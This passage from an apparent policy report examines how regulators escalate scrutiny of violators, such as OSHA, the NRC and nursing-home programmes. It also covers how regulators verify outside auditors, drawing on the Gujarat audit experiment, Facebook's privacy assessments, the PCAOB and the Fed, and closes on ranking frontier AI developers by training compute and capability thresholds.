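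The students responded in the predicted direction, but less sharply than the model implies. A regulator should therefore make the firm's gain exceed its cost by a clear margin. The 50% release rule above gives the firm a gain of 10.2 for a cost of 10, and many real managers would not notice such a small difference.

There is less evidence from real firms, because nobody knows how uninspected firms behave. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Helland found that US pulp and paper mills caught in a violation faced more inspections for one or two quarters afterwards. Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

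High compliance despite low fines has other possible explanations. *Regulatory dealing* proposes that an agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. That theory fits the same broad facts as Harrington's, so those facts are not enough to choose between them.

### What escalation is worth in air pollution

The most detailed estimate of the value of escalation comes from enforcement of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The EPA and state agencies sort plants into those in compliance, ordinary violators and "high priority violators", whose violations are especially serious or repeated. A plant leaves high priority status only after resolving all its outstanding violations.

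In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, or fines would have to be 519% higher to keep damage the same. Their working paper of the same title (2018, revised 2019) describes the data and method in detail and gives almost the same estimates, 167% and 533%.

The data cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013:

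| Status | Inspected in a given quarter | Average fine per quarter | New violation in a given quarter | Invests in pollution control in a given quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% | 17.5% |

High priority violators pay fines about 13 times as high, on average, as regular violators do, although their pollution does only about twice as much damage. A Texas refinery, for example, entered high priority status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The next year, it was fined double the usual amount for a small release similar to earlier ones. It left the status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

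These averages cannot show what escalation achieves, because plants in the worst status differ from the rest. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in four steps:

1. They estimated from the records how regulators inspect and fine plants of each status, and how a plant's status changes after it invests.
2. They modelled a plant that decides each quarter whether to invest, given the inspections and fines it can expect.
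3. They looked for the costs that best explain when real plants invested, and allowed those costs to differ between plants. For 96% of plants, an investment was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000.
4. They simulated the same plants under other rules for fines.

| | Existing escalation | Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | Equal fines for all violators, same pollution damage |
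|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in high priority status | 1.3% | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| Plants inspected in a given quarter | 9.3% | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| Average fine per plant per quarter | $300 | $300 | $1,900 |
| Pollution damage per plant per quarter | $1.5 million | $4.0 million | $1.5 million |

If fines are the same for first-time and repeat violators, a plant that has already violated loses little by staying in violation, so plants that find it expensive to invest in compliance put it off and violations accumulate. Escalation keeps fines low for plants that correct a first violation and raises them for those that do not. This helps an agency that has reason to avoid large fines, for example because they provoke political opposition or drive firms out of business.

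The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When the researchers assumed that all plants have the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by about 21% rather than 167%. The simulation also removed the other drawbacks of high priority status, such as a damaged reputation, but still had inspectors visit violators more often. The estimate therefore doesn't measure the effect of fines alone or of the whole system. Steeper escalation would add little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced the damage by only about 3%.

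### Three schemes and their rules

OSHA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and CMS, the agency that oversees nursing homes, all run schemes of this kind. OSHA's directive, *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022), sets out the criteria for its scheme, which OSHA's page on the programme also lists. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), revised on 14 May, sorts reactors into the columns of a table called the Action Matrix. CMS puts some of the worst nursing homes on its Special Focus Facility list, which the health department's inspector general describes in *Special Focus Facility Program Nursing Homes, 2013–2022* (2025).

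| | OSHA's severe violators | NRC's Action Matrix | Special Focus nursing homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves a firm up | Willful, repeat or uncorrected violations linked to a death, to three or more hospitalizations or to very dangerous hazards | Inspection findings and performance indicators, coloured White, Yellow or Red as the risk rises | A record of serious violations that puts the home among the worst in the country |
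| What it faces | A follow-up inspection within one to two years, and possible inspections of its other sites | Deeper inspections in each column, and shutdown in the last | An inspection every six months, fines and possible loss of public insurance payments |
| What lets it out | Three years after proof of correction, with penalties paid, a follow-up inspection and no new related serious citations | An inspection of the causes and corrections, and in column 4 completion of agreed improvements | Enough improvement to graduate, which CMS wants within two years |

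OSHA's entry rule misses some repeat violators. If nobody has died and fewer than three workers have been hospitalized, an employer normally enters only if a single inspection finds at least two willful, repeat or uncorrected violations involving very dangerous hazards. OSHA forbids its staff to add up the results of separate inspections, so an employer with one such violation at each of five inspections could stay out. The rule is simple to apply, but a regulator that wants to catch persistent offenders should also count violations across inspections.

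Once an employer is in the program, OSHA looks beyond the site where it found the violations. If OSHA has reasonable grounds to suspect a wider pattern and the employer has three or fewer related workplaces, it must inspect them all. If a national list has more than ten workplaces, OSHA randomly picks the first ten to inspect.

States that run their own programmes must have rules at least as effective as OSHA's, and OSHA expected them to adopt its 2022 changes within six months. Virginia's 2013 directive stayed in place until VOSH's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2026) replaced it.

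The NRC's scheme has more steps. In column 1, a reactor gets only routine inspections. A White finding moves it to column 2, a Yellow one to column 3, and a Red one or several Yellow ones to column 4. A reactor is in column 5 when the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can protect the public, and the NRC then orders it to shut down. The criteria for column 3 include only a Yellow finding, so a reactor with repeated White findings would apparently stay in column 2.

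Since the May revision, a White finding that the operator identified itself no longer moves the reactor out of column 1. This gives operators a reason to look for faults themselves and report them. The NRC still reviews the operator's analysis of such a fault during a routine inspection, but the fault no longer triggers a supplemental inspection.

Only five of the 95 reactors in the scheme were in a stricter column for 2025, all of them in the second, and the other 90 were in the first (Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*). In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others it had already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). It justifies the cut partly by pointing to 25 years of improving performance.

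The cut has a drawback, because routine inspections supply many of the findings that move a reactor up to closer scrutiny. In Harrington's example, 38% fewer inspections in the lenient group would reduce the share of time the firm complies from 17% to 11%. Nuclear operators have much stronger reasons than that firm to run safely, since an accident could ruin them. But if the number of White findings falls after the cut, the NRC will struggle to tell whether reactors have become safer or inspectors are missing more problems.

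### Firms released on paperwork

In a record-based scheme, a false certificate saves a firm the cost of the repair and can also get it out of the strict group. Suppose that in Harrington's example the regulator releases any firm in the strict group that sends a certificate, unless an inspector finds a violation that period. By complying, the firm avoids an expected fine of 4 and a 50% chance of another period in the strict group. Avoiding that chance is now worth only about 4.3, so the total benefit of complying is 8.3. This is less than the cost of 10, so the firm sends a false certificate and never complies.

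OSHA's earlier release rule did not require a follow-up inspection. Under a 2012 memorandum by a senior official, Galassi's *Removal Criteria for the Severe Violator Enforcement Program*, an employer could leave the program three years after its citation became final. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA outlines employer removal from violator enforcement program*, the employer also had to correct the violations, pay its penalties, follow any settlement and receive no further serious citations for related hazards. But an employer was very unlikely to receive another citation if no inspector visited.

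The 2022 directive requires at least one follow-up inspection before release, even if OSHA already has documents that prove the correction. It also starts the three-year period when OSHA receives acceptable proof of correction. If a citation became final in January 2023 and the employer proved its correction in December 2025, the employer could have left the programme in January 2026 under the old rule but has to wait until December 2028 under the new one. An employer that contests its citation can start the three years early by correcting the hazard while the case continues.

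Employers can shorten the three years to two if they agree to a stricter settlement and set up a system for finding and correcting hazards. An independent third party must verify the system, so OSHA relies partly on that party's judgement when deciding on early release.

Some employers close the site before OSHA can return. If the business has moved, OSHA must inspect the new location, and if a builder's site has closed, OSHA must inspect at least one of the builder's other sites. If OSHA has not done a follow-up inspection after five years, it can move the employer to a separate "auxiliary" list, where the employer normally stays until OSHA has made contact and verified the correction. These rules stop a firm from clearing its record by closing a site, although an owner who starts a new company under another name may escape the list.

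The NRC guards against early release differently. If a reactor's performance indicator returns to normal before inspectors have checked why it worsened, the NRC issues a finding of the same seriousness, which keeps the reactor in its Action Matrix column until the inspection is complete. For column 2 inspections, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) requires inspectors to ensure that the operator understands the root causes and has identified how far the problem extends.

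### Firms that relapse after release

A firm can also earn its release from extra scrutiny honestly and then break the rules again. The clearest evidence comes from nursing homes, where critics call this "yo-yo compliance", according to NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). HHS OIG's *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes Has Not Yielded Lasting Improvements* (2025) found that nearly two-thirds of the homes in the programme between 2013 and 2022 graduated but soon had the same type of problems again.

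Open Minds' *Nearly Two Thirds Of Nursing Homes That Graduated From The Federal Program* reports that 318 of 495 homes (64%) had a serious deficiency within three years. It calls the 495 homes graduates, but the trade association LeadingAge, in *OIG*, calls them participants. If LeadingAge is right and some of the homes did not graduate, the relapse rate among graduates is higher than 64%.

The figure alone does not prove that the programme has no effect, because it includes no comparison with similarly poor homes that CMS did not select. Most of the period also came before October 2022, when CMS changed the programme so that improvements would last. Still, a programme for the worst homes in the country has failed many residents if most of those homes have serious problems again within three years.

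Harrington's model predicts this kind of relapse. The firm in the example complies in the strict group and stops as soon as it leaves, because complying costs it 10 in every period. Relapse is most tempting where compliance is a running cost such as wages. HHS OIG found that nursing homes that kept their improvements after graduating had higher staffing than those that did not, though better funding may explain both the staffing and the lasting improvements. A factory that has installed a filter saves less by relapsing, but it can still switch the filter off, as the plants in Gujarat could.

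HHS OIG argues that CMS relies too much on fines, which do not require a home to change how it operates, and recommends that CMS use other penalties more. It also wants CMS to consider who owns the homes when selecting them, because a handful of owners have many low-quality ones. CMS rejected both recommendations. It accepted a third, to assess whether it had taken tougher action against homes that graduated and then got worse again, and whether that action worked.

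A regulator can reduce relapse by requiring more than one clean inspection before it releases a firm from extra scrutiny. Suppose a firm that has not reformed has a 40% chance of passing an inspection, because it prepared for the visit or the inspector missed the fault. If the results are independent, requiring one clean inspection would release 40% of such firms, two in a row 16% and three in a row 6%. But requiring more clean inspections also keeps more reformed firms under scrutiny. If a reformed firm has a 10% chance of a new fault at each visit, it will pass three in a row only 73% of the time.

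A firm may comply only until it is released from extra scrutiny. More inspections before release cannot prevent this, so the regulator has to keep watching afterwards. When a reactor leaves column 4, the NRC can continue some of the extra oversight for up to two years, including up to 200 hours of additional inspection. OSHA's directive sets no such period after release, but it requires that a severe violator receive no new serious citations for related hazards during its three years in the programme.

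To save visits, the regulator can assign these later checks at random, and less often as the firm's record improves. If inspectors find the old violation again, the firm should return immediately to the strict tier and need more clean inspections to leave it than it did the first time.

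## Relying on outside auditors

A regulator can have outside auditors do some of its checking. For example, an independent third party verifies a company's safety system before OSHA releases the company early from its severe violator program. Outside auditors can help when a check requires a skill that few inspectors have, such as tracing personal data through a company's software. They can also help when a check requires more people than the regulator employs, or longer access to confidential systems than an inspector gets on a visit.

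Using outside auditors saves the regulator visits, but the regulator must then check whether the auditors' reports are true. The accuracy of the reports depends largely on the terms under which the auditors work.

| What the regulator must check | What can go wrong | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The firm picks a lenient one | The regulator assigns auditors, by lot if possible |
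| Who pays | The auditor loses income by reporting faults, or the fee is too low to cover the work | A common pool pays a fixed fee |
| What the auditor may see | The firm shows it only prepared documents | The auditor picks its own samples and tests the systems |
| To whom it reports | The firm softens or delays bad news | The regulator gets the full report directly |
| Who re-examines its work | Nobody notices a false report | A second team repeats a random share of the checks |

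### Gujarat's audit market

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The state's environmental regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, and its inspections had not enforced pollution limits. Each audited plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator.

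As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, limited them to 15 plants a year and allowed certificates to be withdrawn for false reports. But the regulator thought the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 (roughly $480). For that fee, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

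Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this market for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the usual system and made four changes for the other 233, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
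- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and at the same spots, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

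Repeating one reading in five can catch an auditor who falsifies many of them. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that none of the ten is repeated is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants audited under the usual system. The auditors at those plants did not know that anyone might check their work, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what the plants emitted.

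### False reports and pollution

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

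The four changes cut these false reports by about 80%. But at the plants with reformed audits, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with reformed audits. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

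The plants with reformed audits also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, survey teams found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the usual system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the usual system accounted for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

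The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk, since the regulator reserved its harsh penalties for extreme violators, as it had in the experiment with extra inspections. Truthful auditors can reduce pollution only to the extent that the regulator acts on their reports.

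### Four changes tested as one

The researchers tested random assignment, pooled payment, repeat readings and accuracy bonuses as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each one contributed.

The researchers have some weaker evidence about the bonuses, which began a year after the other reforms. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the plants with reformed audits and hardly changed at those under the usual system. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign them at random, and something else may have changed at the same time.

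The parts of the package also probably depend on each other. If a pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of the work, they will skip measurements. If the regulator raises the fee without requiring repeat readings, a dishonest auditor can keep the extra money. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part of the package has no evidence that it will work on its own.

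Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cost leaves out what plants spend to run their pollution controls. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges' staff might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

Assigning auditors at random every year would work badly for some audits. An accountant needs time to learn a large company's books, so the researchers suggest longer assignments for complex work. In every audit market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

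### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook hired its own assessors under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order required a privacy programme and a report on it from an independent assessor every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness". By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already taken the personal data of 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment. The collection ran from 2014 to 2016 and overlapped with the two years PwC assessed.

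The assessor's task helps explain the miss. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed to Catch Cambridge* quotes the report as basing PwC's opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, describes such reports as attestations, which rely on what the company asserts. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that an audit measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, whereas an assessment of this kind certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. An assessor using this method could confirm that the stamping shop follows its own safety manual, even if the manual never mentions the unguarded press.

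PwC reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, writing that it would have found the controls not effective enough if it had been able to complete that year's assessment, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the scandal had been public for more than a year and the FTC was already investigating, so PwC was confirming a failure that others had found.

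The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and rewrote the terms of its order. Under the new order, the assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing and must not rely primarily on management's statements (FTC, 2019). Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice and can remove the assessor later, according to JD Supra's *FTC Unfriends Facebook*.

Testing matters because an assessor who reads only a company's written policy can miss software that doesn't follow it. In 2018 Facebook announced that apps a person had not used for about three months would lose access to that person's data. In June 2020 one of its engineers found a coding error that let such apps keep receiving private information, according to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*.

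The first assessment under the new terms was much more critical. In 2021 the consulting firm Protiviti found that "substantial" shortfalls remained, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The stricter terms may have caused the change in tone, but Protiviti was also a different assessor, and the programme was in its first six months. The FTC cited the assessor's findings when it proposed further restrictions on the company, by then called Meta (FTC, 2023).

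Meta disputes the FTC's account in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), saying that it complied with every requirement after the first assessment and that the next one had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours. A long assessment can still miss a fault, however. In a later filing, Meta (2024) says that it addressed all of Protiviti's 2021 findings.

Outsiders cannot judge the dispute from the report because the 230-page copy that MLex obtained is so heavily redacted that readers cannot see how many documents Protiviti reviewed or how many people it interviewed. The legal case was also unsettled in April 2026, when the US government was still asking a court to reject Meta's attempt to stop the FTC from reopening the order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

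### Inspecting the auditors

The FTC checks one company's assessor, while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) exists to check the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Congress created the board in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The board re-examines the auditors' work, but the conflict of interest remains because listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

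A PCAOB inspection report has two parts. The board publishes its findings on particular audits at once but withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality control, such as weak supervision of junior staff. It publishes those criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, as PCAOB's *Remediation* explains. In 2011 it published such criticisms of Deloitte, one of the largest firms.

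The threat gives a firm that values its reputation a strong reason to act within the year, and it uses few of the board's resources. But a firm can keep a criticism secret without fully fixing the weakness. According to PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process*, the board asks whether the firm has made "substantial, good faith progress".

The delay leaves investors unaware of the board's criticisms of a firm's quality control while the firm goes on signing audits. If the board issues a report on 1 March 2026, investors cannot read those criticisms before March 2027. The wait is longer if the firm asks the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review the decision to publish. According to PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, published criticisms reflect the firm's effort in those 12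 months and are not a general verdict on the firm.

Inspections can also overlap with corrections. StoneTurn, a consultancy, notes in *Responding to PCAOB State of Flux* (2021) that a firm may be doing the audits that inspectors will examine next before the PCAOB has ruled on its last set of remedies. The next report may then repeat a criticism that the firm has since dealt with. A regulator can reduce this confusion by recording when each fault occurred as well as when inspectors reported it.

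It is hard to tell whether the scheme has improved quality control. In 2025, 73% of the board's enforcement actions over audits alleged breaches of quality control standards, up from 53% in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The rise could mean that firms' quality control got worse or that the board chose different cases. The board finished 37 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024. Members of Congress had proposed abolishing the board, but the SEC approved its budget and it continues to operate.

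### Banks that confirm their own corrections

Bank supervisors can also rely on a bank's internal auditors. They are employees of the bank, not outside auditors, but they know its systems and can see its confidential records.

When examiners from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, find a fault at a bank, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, in urgent cases, a "matter requiring immediate attention". These work much like corrective orders. The bank corrects the fault and its internal auditors validate the correction. The dispute is over how much testing the examiners should then do themselves.

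In October 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told Fed staff to stop duplicating this work unless they had rated the bank's internal audit unsatisfactory. It also told them to close an order as soon as the bank had fully corrected the fault, and to monitor afterward whether the correction lasted.

*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced this memo in April 2026. It requires examiners to assess the internal auditors' validation of a correction and rely on it if it is satisfactory. Examiners may validate a correction themselves only if the bank's internal audit is ineffective, does not exist or has not validated it. The new memo is stricter in that examiners can no longer rely on internal audit just because it has a good general rating, but it drops the instruction to monitor a correction after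 closing the order. If the correction fails later, examiners are to issue a new order or take more forceful action.

Supporters argue that examiners were spending too much time on paperwork and too little on risks that could cause a bank to fail. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, says the Fed is not narrowing its focus "but sharpening it", according to Reg Report's *New, sharpened focus for Fed examiners released* (2025). Repeating a competent auditor's tests takes up the bank's time and the examiners', and a bank that has corrected a fault can fairly expect the order to be closed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine welcomes a clear path to finality in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

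Roland (2025) called the statement "bank-friendly" in *US Fed supervisors told to defer to bank's own enforcement audits*, and Michael Barr, a Fed governor, objected to the 2025 changes. The consultancy Forvis Mazars expects friction when internal auditors and examiners reach different conclusions about the same correction (*FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles Impact on Internal Audit*, 2025).

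The Gujarat experiment suggests that an internal auditor whose employer wants an order closed has a motive to approve the correction, just as an auditor hired by a polluting plant does. The Fed's examiners must judge the auditor's validation, but if they only read the file, they may miss a false result that a repeat test would catch.

The comparison with Gujarat is limited because its regulator barely read its auditors' reports, while the Fed's examiners supervise the bank and can judge its internal audit over many years. Repeating a random sample of validations, as with closed orders in workplace safety, would settle much of the argument. However, the April memo appears to rule out such repeats at any bank whose internal audit has done its work adequately.

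Both memos are instructions to staff, not regulations, so the Fed can quickly change them again. To learn whether the April version works, the Fed would need to compare how often closed faults return now with how often they returned in earlier years.

### Judging one auditor's report

Suppose a regulator has ordered a fuel company to fit a working overfill alarm on each of its 400 storage tanks at five depots. The company sends in a report from an auditor, who writes that 38 of the 40 alarms checked were working and considers the order carried out. The regulator goes through six points before closing the order.

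| Point | Question | What the regulator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the report cover everything in the order? | The auditor went to four depots with 320 tanks |
| Access | Did the auditor test the thing itself? | It set off 25 alarms, and for the other 15 it read the company's logs |
| Sample | Who chose the items? | The auditor drew the 25 at random from all 320, but depot managers suggested the 15 |
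| Exceptions | What failed, and what did the auditor do about it? | Two of the 25 alarms failed, and the company repaired both that day |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else does it sell to the firm? | The company did both, and the auditor also designed its alarm system |
| Re-check | Has anyone repeated the work? | No |

The report does not cover the 80 tanks at the fifth depot, so the regulator cannot close the order there. At the other four depots, only the 25 random tests are good evidence. Two of those 25 alarms failed, a rate of 8%, compared with the 5% that "38 out of 40" suggests. At that rate, about 26 of the 320 tanks would have faulty alarms, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 80. The company repaired the two faulty alarms the auditor found, but this does not fix any on the tanks nobody tested.

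Even if all 25 alarms had worked, up to about 11% of the rest could still have been faulty, by the same calculation as for random inspections.

The auditor has also been checking a system that it designed, so the regulator should test the auditor too. The regulator sends an inspector, unannounced and within two weeks, to set off a random ten of the 23 alarms that the auditor recorded as working. If the auditor invented the results for five of the 23 and those five alarms do not work, the inspector has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

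The regulator keeps the order open whatever the inspector finds. It tells the company to test all 400 alarms and send the result for each. It also names a different auditor to repeat a random sample of those tests.

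## Ranking AI developers when their risk is uncertain

Workplace regulators rank sites because they cannot visit them all. Frontier AI developers are few enough for a regulator to visit each one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten in the United States. The regulator would still have to rank them, because governments have few people with the skill to examine these firms and each firm has a great deal to examine. It has to decide how much time to spend on each company, and whether to spend it on the company's security, one of its models, its staff's own use of a model, or a release planned for next month.

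### What carries over from workplaces

Examiners should still rank developers by averted harm, starting with the one whose risk they can reduce most, even if another's risk is higher.

Random checks are also still useful, but within each company. A regulator with ten developers doesn't need to choose companies at random, but one developer may run hundreds of internal tools on the same model, and examiners can check a random sample of them. If 5% of the tools lack the safeguards the developer describes, 59 checks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one, as with closed orders.

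Regulators cannot rank AI developers by incident rates the way they rank workplaces by injury rates, because severe AI incidents are too rare. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of a severe incident every year. The chance that none of them has one in five years is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the yearly chance were only 0.2%, it would be 90%. Five years without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the risk is low, and no evidence about which developer is the most dangerous. A statistical model would also have too little data. The Norwegian researchers trained theirs on tens of thousands of inspections, and no regulator will ever have that many for ten companies.

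Capabilities also change between visits. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1 significantly outperformed every other leading model, particularly in mathematics and coding, and that nearly all of OpenAI's main competitors then copied the approach. A ranking made that August would have been out of date by October. A regulator should therefore redo its ranking both at fixed dates and after events such as a release, a jump in test results or a large new internal use.

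The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, has begun to treat companies differently. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, in two sets. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. This second set is similar to OSHA's list of employers that failed to send their injury form, since in both cases a firm draws attention by staying silent. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

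### The thresholds now in law

Four laws now set thresholds that determine which developers or models have special duties. All four use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Law | Model threshold | Company threshold | Main duties above the thresholds | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from attack | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
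| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement renewed at least every two years | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

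The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A company can rebut this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of parameters and the size of its data set, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. Models already on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

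The California, New York and Illinois laws share their thresholds (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). New York first defined a "large" developer by compute, then switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because leading developers will operate in all of them.

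A regulator can use these thresholds to list developers but not to rank them. A developer that trains a model with just over 10²⁶ operations has the same duties as one that uses 50 times as many. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but under none of the state laws.

The thresholds also need updating. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the EU law's preamble, calls for adjusting the compute figure over time and adding measures of capability. The Commission can do this, but the July 2026 text still had the original 10²⁵. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are good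 criteria for any indicator, but a regulator ranking developers must also consider how closely the indicator tracks the danger.

### Training compute

Compute does well on California's questions. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could track chips and energy to see who was scaling up, and could roughly predict what a training run would produce. But it links these advantages to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and developers now get much of their progress in other ways.

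One of those ways is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Another is to give a finished model more computing time for each question. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small version of o1, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, yet it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. They add that no research has found models above 10²⁶ operations to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the American figure mirrors the one in a 2023 federal executive order.

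A developer can also influence the count. Suppose it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The model exceeds the American threshold only if the operations used to generate the data are included. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total but does not mention artificial data. Similar questions arise over failed training runs that the developer restarts, and over models that keep learning after release.

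A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross it, including some far from the frontier, and as methods improve, developers can build dangerous models below it. Compute is still useful for noticing that a company has started a very large training run, but it is a poor guide to which of several large developers needs the closest examination.

### Measured capabilities

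Test results measure the danger more directly. Examiners can measure how well a model breaks into a protected computer network or answers questions about making a pathogen. The regulator needs common tests to rank developers this way. SB 53 lets each large developer define its own capability thresholds, so two developers could get the same result and only one treat it as alarming.

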